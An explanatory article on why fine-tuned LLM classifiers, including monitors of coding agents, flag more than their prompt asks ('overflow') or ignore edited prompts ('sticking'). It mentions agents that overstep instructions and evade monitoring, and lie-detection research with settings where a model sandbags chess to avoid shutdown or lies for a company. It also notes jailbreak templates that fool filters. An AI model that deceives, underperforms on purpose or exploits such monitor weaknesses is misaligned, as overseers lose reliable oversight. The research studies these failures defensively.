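# Overflow and sticking: when a fine-tuned classifier takes its task from the training data instead of the prompt

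## What does it mean for a fine-tuned classifier to follow its prompt?

Overflow and sticking are two faults of text classifiers built from large language models. A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into categories, in the simplest case by answering a yes-or-no question such as whether an email is spam. Companies use language models for this when the question is too subtle for a list of forbidden words, for instance whether a user is asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. Developers write the question in the model's prompt in ordinary language. They often also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples, because this tends to make its answers more accurate. The risk is that the fine-tuned model then answers the question it learned from the examples instead of the one in the prompt.

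Martin and Roger (2026) named the two faults in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. A classifier overflows when it flags more than its prompt asks for, and it sticks when it keeps applying its old question after the prompt has changed. Defining either fault exactly requires some background, starting with how a language model gives a yes-or-no answer.

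### From a criterion to a decision

The model receives a classification prompt, which contains the criterion, and a transcript to label, such as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The cyber-harm prompt that Martin and Roger used lists what to block (breaking into accounts, phishing emails, stolen credentials, stalking) and what to allow (explanations of how attacks work, security testing for a client, defence). The transcript follows, and the prompt ends with an instruction to output only "1" if the transcript meets the criterion or "0" if it does not.

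A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ordinary text generation picks one token and moves on. A classifier can skip the picking and use the two probabilities that matter:

score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

Dividing by the sum discards any probability the model gave to other tokens. Guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether content breaks a safety policy, have worked this way for years with different answer words. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) takes its score from the probability of the first token, "safe" or "unsafe". Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses "Yes" and "No", and its formula adds one constant that sharpens or flattens the scores and another that pulls them towards one half.

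Log-odds express the same information on a different scale. They are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", so zero means that the model is undecided. The scale is useful because it separates scores that look almost the same near 0 or 1. For example, scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 have log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2.

Suppose, for illustration, that a transcript gets log-odds of 2. Then "1" is e² ≈ 7.39 times as probable as "0", and the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.88. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a transcript. The classifier flags this transcript if the threshold is 0.5 (log-odds of 0), but not if it is 0.95 (log-odds of about 2.94).

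A lower threshold catches more of the content a classifier is meant to flag, but it also wrongly flags more innocent users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set one classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two positives have log-odds of 3 and 0.5 and two negatives have log-odds of 1 and −2 (also invented), the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For very strong classifiers, Martin and Roger use logAUC, a variant that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, where a deployed classifier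 would have to operate.

AUC has two limitations that matter for overflow and sticking. First, it depends only on how the classifier ranks examples, so adding 5 to every log-odds value doesn't change it, even though the classifier may now flag nearly everything. Second, it covers only the examples in the test set. If a cyber-harm classifier's test set contains no chemistry, its AUC doesn't measure how the classifier handles chemistry.

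### Three ways to build such a classifier

The approach that takes the least work is to write a prompt and not fine-tune the model. This requires no labelled data, and the rule can be changed by editing the prompt. Martin and Roger count the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among the current uses of prompting alone. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that ran on Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, with a fixed prompt template and three slots that users can edit: what counts as trusted, what to block and what to exempt. In a first pass, the classifier answers only "yes" or "no" to whether an action should be blocked. It makes a second pass, with written reasoning, only if the answer is "yes". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default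 in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

When a classifier relies on prompting alone, there are few ways to fix it if the prompt falls short. The two passes together let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic found no rewording of the prompt that helped more than it hurt.

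A developer with plenty of labelled examples can instead fine-tune a model for one task. Cunningham and colleagues did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes routinely using small classifiers with fixed policies to pick out content about biology or self-harm for a slower model to examine. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI observed that those trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, its own model for applying written policies. But changing the rule requires new labels and another training run.

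In traditional single-task training, the classifier's input never includes the policy, so the classifier has to learn it from the labels. A developer can instead put the same written criterion in the prompt for every example. Martin and Roger trained their classifiers this way, and observed overflow and sticking in this setting. Because the prompt is still there, the classifier looks as if an operator could steer it.

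The remaining option is to fine-tune on many tasks, each with its own prompt, to try to get both the accuracy of training and a rule that can be edited. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2, Google's open model, in its 9-billion-parameter version, on policies that contradict one another, so that the same text has different labels under different policies. The resulting model takes any written policy and a text, and returns a single token, 0 or 1. On the team's own hate-speech test, it had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model from 2024. On harassment, its score was only 73%, but GPT-4o's was much lower.

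Engineers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, are trying out the successor model, described in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*. They reported on Phabricator, their public task tracker, that they had deployed it in an experimental part of their production system. Other developers offer the same kind of interface. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents guard models for user-defined policies, and Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) takes a policy question in plain language and returns yes or no.

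The main drawback of training on many tasks is the data it requires. Chakrabarti and colleagues needed policies so clear that independent readers would assign the same labels, and they needed the same texts labeled under multiple policies. Policies that clear may not be possible for a topic on which careful readers disagree.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

In supervised fine-tuning a developer feeds the model inputs together with the correct outputs and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the correct outputs become more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. In single-token training only the one-token answer counts towards it:

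loss = −ln P(correct answer | transcript, prompt)

The developer masks the prompt and the transcript, which may be thousands of tokens long, out of the loss. The loss then depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer. In a hypothetical example where the correct answer is "1", the loss is 0.22 if the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1. A model that checks the transcript against every clause of the criterion gets the same loss as one that merely recognises the topic, if both give the correct answer the same probability.

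Martin and Roger did not adjust all the weights. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, its weight matrices. For a frozen matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices B and A and uses

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

where the rank r is the number of columns of B and of rows of A, and α is a scaling constant. With a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 (a size chosen for illustration) and a rank of 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers and leaves 16.8 million alone, a ratio of about 1.6%. Martin and Roger set both r and α to 32, so the scaling factor is 1, and attached such additions to all the attention and MLP projection layers, the model's main processing steps. Chakrabarti and colleagues also used LoRA for CoPE.

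LoRA saves computing power and makes it easier to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. It adds new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so if the fine-tuned model doesn't follow a prompt that the original model handled correctly, the added weights are responsible.

### Following the prompt, stated exactly

The classifier is a function f(x, p) of the transcript x and the classification prompt p. Its value is 1 or 0 after a threshold turns the score into a decision. The correct label, y(x, p), also depends on both x and p, because the same action can violate one policy and be acceptable under another, as Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out for AI agents in *AdaGuard*.

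Now keep the transcript and swap the prompt p for another prompt p′. A classifier follows its prompt if two things hold:

- where the swap changes the correct label, so that y(x, p′) ≠ y(x, p), the answer changes with it;
- where the swap leaves the correct label alone, the answer stays as it was.

A classifier can easily meet either condition without the other. For example, a classifier that ignores its prompt completely, so that f(x, p) is really some function g(x) of the transcript, meets the second condition perfectly. Martin and Roger found that their fine-tuned classifiers performed just as well when they paraphrased the prompt, or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0". This is good evidence that the classifiers are stable under harmless edits, but g(x) would have passed the same test, so it isn't evidence that their answers would change under an edit that matters.

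*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image classifiers, pairs an image with two policies that require opposite labels and gives credit only if the classifier gets both right. A classifier that calls everything unsafe gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs.

A classifier can also respond to a change of prompt without following it, which is visible in its scores but not in its decisions. Suppose the change should turn a "yes" into a "no", and the log-odds of "yes" fall from 6 to 2 (invented numbers). The prompt had an effect, but at a probability threshold of 0.5 the answer is still "yes", so the classifier has failed to follow the prompt.

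### Overflow and sticking

An invented neighbourhood forum illustrates both definitions. The forum forbids selling animals, and its classifier's prompt is "Does this post offer a pet for sale?" The developer fine-tuned the classifier on adverts for puppies and kittens, labelled 1, and on posts about street lamps and school fairs, labelled 0.

*Overflow* means that the classifier learns a broader boundary than its prompt states and flags cases the prompt excludes. For example, the classifier flags a forum post advertising a used bicycle, even though its prompt is unchanged from training and excludes such posts. Every advert in the training data was for a pet, and the classifier learned to flag adverts in general. Bicycle adverts are an adjacent category, which is content that resembles the trained category but lies outside the criterion. In symbols, f(x, p) = 1 although y(x, p) = 0, across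 a whole adjacent category. An isolated false alarm is not overflow, since every classifier produces some.

*Sticking* means that the classifier keeps applying the training criterion when the prompt specifies a different one. Suppose the forum starts allowing pet sales and collecting notices about missing animals, so the operator changes the prompt to "Does this post report a lost pet?" The correct answer for an advert for puppies is now 0, but a classifier that sticks still returns 1. The correct label for the same post under the new prompt, y(x, p′), is called its counterfactual label. A classifier that sticks returns the old label, y(x, p), instead. This counts as sticking only if the model could have answered the new question before fine-tuning, because otherwise it may simply be bad at the new task.

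Overflow appears when the prompt stays the same but the classifier is given a new kind of text. Martin and Roger saw it when a classifier trained on cyber harm also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation. Sticking appears when the prompt changes but the text is familiar. The same classifier kept answering "yes" to cyber harm after they had asked it whether the user was French. They relate both problems to shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that fits its training data but fails on other data.

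Operators often choose a prompted classifier because they can edit its rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that checks programmers' messages for sensitive data before they reach a coding agent, uses a policy file as its only configuration. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. This works only if f depends on p in the right way. If the classifier overflows, it blocks people whose posts the policy permits, and the operator will find no mistake in the policy. If it sticks, the operator's edit has no effect, and no error message appears because the output is still a well-formed 1 or 0, possibly with a very confident score. The old test set won't reveal the problem either, because its labels follow the old policy and the classifier still matches them. Detecting the problem requires fresh labels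 under the new policy, which an operator who edited the prompt to avoid relabelling is unlikely to have.

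## Why would a model take its task from the data instead of the prompt?

The single-token loss doesn't distinguish between the criterion in the prompt and any other rule that assigns the same labels to the training examples, so the model can learn either. Martin and Roger attribute both overflow and sticking to the model inferring its task from the training data when it should take it from the prompt. Researchers had already documented such shortcut learning in image classifiers and many other neural networks.

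### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In one example, a neural network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the picture. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, and it had learned little about pneumonia itself.

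The usual way of testing a classifier can't detect this. Developers split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the metal tokens appear in both parts. A model that learned the shortcut passes that test just as one that learned the intended rule does, and only data that differ systematically from the training data can reveal which one it learned.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore fit the data: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. A standard network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. People would have used shape, but the network could not have learned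 that from the training pictures.

Fine-tuned language models still do this, according to an October 2026 audit, *Auditing Failure Attribution*. Xu and Gao (2026) studied judges, language models that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that went wrong. One set of 311 logs came from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. Each log had 30 steps and one error that the benchmark's makers had injected. The injection also affected the agent's written reasoning, which stops at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 logs. Picking the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning says.

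Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, twice each. They used LoRA and computed the loss only on the answer, much as in single-token training. On logs from tasks that were not in their training data, all four fine-tuned judges scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 58.8%.

Another language model then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible sentences about the task. This left the original actions, observations and reasoning unchanged, so the correct answer stayed the same. The smaller model fell to 2.3% in one training run and 0.6% in the other, and the larger one fell to 64.0% and 68.8%. These are losses of 31 to 99 points. With the same edit, GPT-4.1 lost only 4.2 points, and the larger Qwen model lost 4.5 points before fine-tuning.

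Xu and Gao checked whether the added text was simply distracting by testing a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately, so it cannot detect where the reasoning stops. Its score fell 9 points, far less than those of the fine-tuned judges. They also added a stock sentence to the logs. In one training run of the smaller model, the score fell 59.2 points when the sentence was in every step after the error, and did not fall when it was in every step before the error.

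So the fine-tuned judges depended on where the reasoning ended, but the exact rule they learned is unclear. If they had only picked the last step with reasoning, the edit should have moved their answers to step 30. At most 8.4% of the answers moved there, and most of the wrong answers were other steps after the error.

This evidence comes from one agent and one method of injecting errors, and Xu and Gao never changed the task they gave the judges, so it doesn't demonstrate overflow or sticking. But it does show that we can infer little from a near-perfect score on held-out data about the rule that produced it.

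### What the training data leave open

For a cyber-harm classifier, the gap in the data is easy to draw. Suppose that every conversation is either harmful or benign, and either about computers or about chemistry. Training fills only the two cyber cells:

| | Cyber | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | In training, label 1 | Missing: "harmful" gives 1, "harmful and cyber" gives 0 |
| Benign | In training, label 0 | Missing: both rules give 0 |

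The training data rule out a classifier that flags everything about computers, because it would get the benign cyber conversations wrong. But "harmful" and "harmful and cyber" both fit the data perfectly. They differ only on harmful chemistry, so a model that learns "harmful" overflows by flagging it.

There are four ways to fill the two missing cells, and all four fit the training data. The other two are "harmful or about chemistry" and an odd rule that flags harmful cyber conversations and benign chemistry ones. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because another 50,000 cyber conversations would all fall in cells that are already filled. Geirhos and colleagues make the more general point that shortcuts rarely disappear just because a dataset grows.

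The data can be too easy even within the cells they fill. Martin and Roger generated their cyber conversations with a language model, which they told to avoid grey areas and keep to clear-cut cases. The classification prompt contains careful distinctions, such as between testing a client's security and breaking in without permission. On clear-cut conversations, a model may well get the right label from a general impression of harmful intent, without using those distinctions.

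A person reading the prompt could fill in the chemical cells, since the prompt is about cyber harm, but its wording leaves some doubt. The criterion begins with an instruction to "block requests seeking to harm systems or people", which could also cover a request for help with a chemical weapon. Only the list that follows makes it clear that the subject is computers and online abuse. Loose wording like this may make overflow easier, but it can't be the whole cause, because Martin and Roger's model began to flag chemical harm only after training.

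Sticking has a similar explanation, except that what is missing from the data is other prompts. Every training example comes with the same prompt, p₀, so the average loss over n examples is

loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, p₀)

where xᵢ is a transcript and yᵢ its label. No other prompt appears in the formula. A rule that reads the prompt and a rule that ignores it have exactly the same loss as long as they agree under p₀. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, cite an experiment by Webson and Pavlick that fits this: models fine-tuned on irrelevant or misleading instructions performed about as well as models fine-tuned on proper ones.

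Training still affects what the model does under other prompts, because the weights are shared. LoRA adds the same matrices B and A to the model whatever the prompt is. For an internal vector h, they contribute B·A·h (times a scaling constant), so similar vectors get similar contributions. If the same transcript produces partly similar vectors under two questions, part of what the model learned for the old question carries over to the new one. Training could in principle teach the model to switch the contribution off when the question changes, but with a single prompt in the data, the training loss doesn't depend on whether the model does this. This explanation is inferred from the structure of LoRA, and Martin and Roger did not measure the internal vectors.

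### An additive example

In the simplest version of this carry-over, training adds a constant to the log-odds of "yes" for every harmful cyber transcript, under any prompt. Suppose the constant is 5 (all the numbers in this example are invented). The transcript below is a harmful cyber request from a user who isn't French.

| Prompt | Log-odds before training | Log-odds after training | Probability of "yes" after training |
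|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this cyber harm?" | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| "Is the user French?" | −4 | 1 | 0.73 |

Training made the model confident under the cyber prompt, where it had been undecided, as intended. Under the other prompt, training raised the model's probability that the user is French from 0.02, which was about right, to 0.73, so the classifier now gives the wrong answer at a threshold of 0.5.

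In this example, the prompt still affects the model's output. Switching from one question to the other shifts the log-odds by 4.5, the same as before training, but that shift is no longer enough to change the answer.

Whether the classifier sticks also depends on the starting log-odds. If the untrained model's log-odds had been −7, the same addition would have raised them only to −2, a 0.12 probability of "yes", and the answer would still have been correctly "no". One classifier can therefore stick on some questions and follow the prompt on others, so an operator who gets sensible answers with one new prompt has learned little about the next.

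AUC can miss the problem too. Suppose French users start with a score of 3 and everyone else with −4, half of each group sends harmful cyber requests, and training adds 5 to the scores of those who do. The French users then score 8 or 3, and the others 1 or −4. Every French user still ranks above every other user, so the AUC is 1, even though the classifier calls half of the non-French users French. If training had added 8 instead, the French users would score 11 or 3 and the others 4 or −4, and the AUC would drop to 0.75.

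A constant shift is a simplification. Real training presumably also lowers the log-odds of benign transcripts, and the size of the shift will vary between transcripts.

### Why one fitting rule wins

The wrong rule and the rule that follows the prompt have the same training loss, so a model could learn either. This doesn't explain why it learns the wrong one, especially if it could already answer the new question before training and so started with something like the right rule.

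Xu and Gao's audit shows that training data can only loosely determine what a model learns. They trained the larger model twice on the same logs, changing only the random seed, and both runs reached 99.7%. When they put the stock sentence into the steps after the error, one run lost 13.2 points and the other lost 1.3. The logs also contained a second shortcut, in the wording of the faulty step. The word-based classifier found every error from the wording alone, and it still found 91% after the edit that sharply reduced the fine-tuned judges' accuracy. The judges could have kept most of their accuracy by learning to use the wording, but they came to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

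Geirhos and colleagues argue that neural networks learn whichever solution is easiest for them. How easy a solution is depends on the combination of architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. In the star and moon example, a convolutional network could not have used position at all, because it handles all parts of a picture alike. This explanation can become circular if the only evidence that a rule was easy is that the network learned it, so it needs separate evidence that the rule was easy.

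The loss function provides some. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the loss used in single-token training, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. The arithmetic is short. If the model gives no probability to tokens other than "1" and "0", the force with which one example pushes on the log-odds is

push = 1 − P(correct answer)

In the additive example, the harmful cyber transcript starts at log-odds of 0.5, where the push is 0.38. At log-odds of 5.5, the push is 0.004, about ninety times weaker. If "harmful" is the first rule to bring the training examples to that point, hardly any push remains to refine it into "harmful and cyber". Even a stronger push wouldn't favor the narrower rule, because the training data has no examples that distinguish the two.

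Another possibility is that general rules are easier to learn than narrow ones. Soligo, Turner and colleagues have made a similar argument about emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They argue that the general solution is easier to learn or more stable than the narrow one.

A toy classifier shows how this could produce overflow. Let *harm* be 1 for a harmful transcript and 0 for a benign one, let *cyber* be 1 or 0 in the same way, and let

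log-odds = a · harm + b · cyber + c

Suppose the training targets are 5 for harmful cyber transcripts and −5 for benign ones (these numbers are invented too). Then a must be 10, and b and c must add up to −5. The data can't determine b and c separately, because *cyber* is 1 in every training example. If the penalty is the sum of the squares of a, b and c, it is lowest when b = c = −2.5, where it equals 112.5. A harmful chemical transcript then gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so the classifier flags it with even more confidence than it flags cyber harm. To avoid flagging chemical harm, c has to be below −10. For example, a = 10, b = 6 and c = −11 fits the training data and gives this narrower rule, but its penalty is 257, more than twice as high.

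A real classifier starts from a pretrained model that already reads its prompt, so the sizes of the changes it needs could be quite different. The calculation only shows that a preference for small changes can be enough to produce overflow.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed another explanation, that language models implicitly infer which task they face and that fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. Martin and Roger describe overflow and sticking in a similar way. In probabilistic terms, the inferred task depends on both the evidence in the prompt and a prior learned in training.

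Here is the French question again, with new invented numbers. Before training, the prompt makes "is the user French?" 1,000 times as likely to be the task as "is this cyber harm?". Training then multiplies the odds of the cyber task by 10,000 whenever the transcript looks like the training data. The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of the cyber task, a probability of 0.91. If the model would say "yes" with probability 0.99 on the cyber task and 0.02 on the French one, its overall probability of saying "yes" is 0.91 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.02 ≈ 0.90.

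The inference account and the constant addition would both produce sticking, but they predict different effects from a more emphatic prompt. Suppose an operator repeats the question and adds worked examples, so that the prompt now favours the French task by a million to one. On the inference account, the odds return to 100 to 1 for the French question, and the probability of "yes" falls to about 0.03. If training has instead added 5 under every prompt, the shift is still 5, and the more emphatic prompt helps only as far as it would have made the untrained model surer of its answer. Martin and Roger did not run this comparison. They did observe, as both accounts would predict, that sticking didn't arise when they gave the cyber-harm classifier a new prompt together with transcripts of coding agents. They attributed this to how different those transcripts were.

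The work on emergent misalignment and implicit inference was not about classifiers with a criterion in the prompt. The closest test on classifiers comes from Clymer and colleagues, who studied reward models, which predict which of two responses better follows an instruction. Some of their results looked very good. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, on Python programming instructions, and it reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history. This could suggest that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

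Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed on examples designed to distinguish following instructions from other rules the models might have learned. In a simplified version of one example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks, and not to answer in capitals even though doing so would earn $100. Clymer and colleagues found that the models typically preferred responses with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability, and responses that resembled the writing of people on the internet. Methods that work on a model's internal representations did better than standard fine-tuning, but were still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 hardest tests.

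This suggests that the rule a model learns is often one that pretraining has already made prominent. Clymer and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that fine-tuning mostly draws out concepts a model already has rather than teaching it new ones. "Harmful" is plausibly such a concept for a modern language model, which would make it an easy rule to learn. But their models date from 2023 and chose between pairs of responses, and none of these studies directly tests why training favours one rule over another in a prompted yes-or-no classifier.

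### When the behaviour depends on the exact training prompt

When the prompt never varies in the training data, a model can fit the data by ignoring the prompt, but it can also learn the new behaviour only for that exact prompt. The 2026 post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* defines *conditionalization* as a behaviour being substantially stronger with some pattern from the training data than with a varied set of prompts that lack the pattern. For a classifier, the benefit of fine-tuning would then disappear as soon as an operator edited the prompt.

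The additive example can accommodate all of the possibilities. The table gives the log-odds of "yes" for the same harmful cyber transcript, assuming that the untrained model gives 0.5 for a paraphrase of the cyber prompt as well:

| What training adds (invented numbers) | Training prompt | Paraphrase | "Is the user French?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 under every prompt: sticking | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 5 under prompts that ask about cyber harm: following the prompt | 5.5 | 5.5 | −4 |
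| 5 under the exact training prompt only: conditionalization | 5.5 | 0.5 | −4 |

The training loss measures only the first column, which is the same in every row. Testing with a paraphrase reveals conditionalization but can't distinguish sticking from following the prompt. Sticking shows up when the classifier is given a new question, but a conditionalized classifier passes that test because it goes back to behaving like the untrained model.

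Martin and Roger's classifiers passed the paraphrase test, and their answers on individual examples agreed more closely between the "1"/"0" and "yes"/"no" formats after training than before. This is evidence against conditionalization on the exact wording. Since the cyber-harm classifier also failed on the French question, the top row describes it best.

Conditionalization does seem to happen in other experiments. The 2026 post re-examines experiments on inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers train a model with a prompt that openly requests an unwanted trait, then remove the prompt in the hope that the trait disappears too. To test whether any fixed prompt might have part of this effect, whatever it says, the experimenters put irrelevant sentences into the training prompt, such as a fact about Venus, and then evaluated the model without them.

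One experiment used about 10,000 examples to teach a model pairs of traits, such as answering in French and being playful. Removing irrelevant sentences that had been present during training partly or fully suppressed some of the traits. With a single fixed inoculation prompt, the model lost the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Using thousands of rephrasings of that prompt instead restored most of the wanted trait, as one would expect if the model had been relying on the repeated wording.

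Irrelevant prompts suppressed traits strongly in some of the post's seven setups and moderately in others, and one setup was inconclusive. In another, which taught a model to answer school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, the traits carried over to ordinary chat better with irrelevant prompts than without them. The post's caveats include weaker models and a single random seed for each data point. All the experiments measured traits in generated text, so none shows conditionalization in a classifier.

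The Spanish experiment may help to explain why a fixed training prompt can lead to such different results. When the experimenters removed the irrelevant training prompt and tested the model on new maths problems of the kind it had trained on, both traits were still close to their maximum. The old behaviour survived the change of prompt because the rest of the input was familiar. Martin and Roger saw sticking in the same situation. A reply in the comments under the post also suggests that conditionalization mainly weakens behaviour far from the training data and has less effect on behaviour close to it.

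If that is right, the transcript can serve as a cue just as the prompt can, and a classifier could have both problems after an operator changes the criterion. It would keep applying the old criterion to familiar transcripts, and it would lose what it had gained from training when the transcripts were unfamiliar.

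## How can you tell that the learned boundary is too broad?

Training on one kind of content often changes how a model handles other kinds, and developers usually welcome this. Martin and Roger were mainly looking for such transfer when they came across overflow and sticking. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on cyber-harm conversations and then gave it a different job: reading logs of AI agents at work on coding tasks and deciding whether the agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody had requested. They changed the prompt to match, so that it listed side tasks, sabotage and attempts to evade monitoring. The cyber-trained model had never seen a labelled agent log, but it gained 75% as much as a model trained on such logs:

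recovered share = (AUC after cyber training − AUC before) / (AUC after training on agent logs − AUC before)

For example, if the AUC were 0.60 before training, 0.75 after cyber training and 0.80 after training on agent logs, cyber training would give 0.15 / 0.20 = 75% of the gain from training on agent logs. Cyber harm was the training topic closest to the agent logs, and it helped more than chemical harm or film reviews. Adding cyber conversations also helped when the developers had some agent logs to train on, and performance was still improving at 14 cyber conversations per log.

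What separates useful transfer from overflow is whether the current prompt includes the case. Suppose that training on cyber harm has made a model readier to flag two other kinds of transcript:

| Current prompt | Transcript | Correct label | A flag is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did the agent do anything unrequested?" | An agent secretly turns off logging | 1 | Useful transfer |
| "Is this chemical harm?" | A user asks how to make a nerve agent | 1 | Useful transfer |
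| "Is this cyber harm?" | A user asks how to make a nerve agent | 0 | Overflow |

The nerve-agent request appears under two prompts, and the same rise in its score is good under one and bad under the other. So you can't tell that a classifier's boundary is too broad from a list of what it flags unless you also know which prompt it was given.

The difference matters most to operators who narrow a policy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with a default list of more than 80 fine-grained types of risk, which an operator can replace with a subset or a narrower version. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of a policy that allows sexual content, so the guard should pass images that a stricter policy would block. If the guard overflows, it still flags content in a category that the operator has removed from the policy.

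### When the boundary comes out too narrow

Fine-tuning can also produce a classifier that flags less than its prompt covers. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognise lies told by language models. They built 12 settings that lead a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. In one, the model speaks for a company and gives a false reason for a product recall. In another, it plays chess badly because it has been told it will be shut down if its rating rises too high.

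Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with LoRA on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half. They computed the loss only on the answer token, "A" for a lie and "B" for the truth. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting without fine-tuning. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and neither further training nor adding more kinds of lie to the training data closed the gap. Prompts such as "Did you lie?" cover every kind of lie, so the detectors missed cases that the prompt covered.

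Roger worked on both studies, and their training methods are similar, so the method alone probably doesn't explain why one boundary was too broad and the other too narrow. The subject matter might explain the difference in several ways.

Hopkins and colleagues found that surface resemblance predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. A detector trained on false denials of an ability involving ASCII characters also caught models pretending to be bad at chess, and both kinds of transcript contain claims of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help detect lies told in role-play. By comparison, Martin and Roger's harmful cyber and chemical conversations resemble each other closely. They generated both sets with the same pipeline and in the same format, and the assistant complies with the harmful request in both.

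Tasks also differ in whether the transcript contains the evidence for the label. A reader can usually recognise a request for a nerve agent from the request itself, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Hopkins and colleagues determined what it believed by questioning it separately, in a conversation that was not part of the detector's input. They also suggest that a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, in which case training could not teach it to report that cause.

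The labels may also be a problem. About 25% of the lie labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information, including 46% of the labels for one kind of lie. If a label partly reflects how a setting was built, a detector can do well by learning to recognise the setting.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the two studies also differ in their models and datasets. But if the classifier flags whatever resembles its training positives, "too broad" and "too narrow" describe the same behaviour. The classifier overflows when the prompt's definition is narrower than the range of cases it flags, and misses cases when the definition is wider.

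A single classifier can flag harmless questions and miss harmful ones. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes tests from early 2025 of specialised filters for chatbots. Most flagged every question written in a jailbreak template, which is stock wording meant to trick a chatbot into dropping its rules, even when the question was about a recipe for hot chocolate. The same filters often passed a plain question about how to make a bomb. Some of them, including LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, specialise in detecting jailbreaks, so flagging the hot chocolate question may have been correct for their purpose.

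### Over-flagging by guard models

Many studies from 2025 and 2026 report that guard models flag too much, but few of them measure overflow. Flagging counts as overflow only if the content belongs to an adjacent category, the prompt excludes it, and the flagging results from training.

Harmless text that contains alarming words doesn't meet the first condition. XSTest, a widely used test set, consists of such text, for example a question about how to kill a computer process. Flagging that question is a plain false positive, since ending a computer process is harmless under any sensible policy. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, flagged 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate than Arbiter's on a test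 of the same kind.

Elsewhere, the guard and the benchmark follow different policies. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found nearly the opposite. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items, and all four dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, which wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average.

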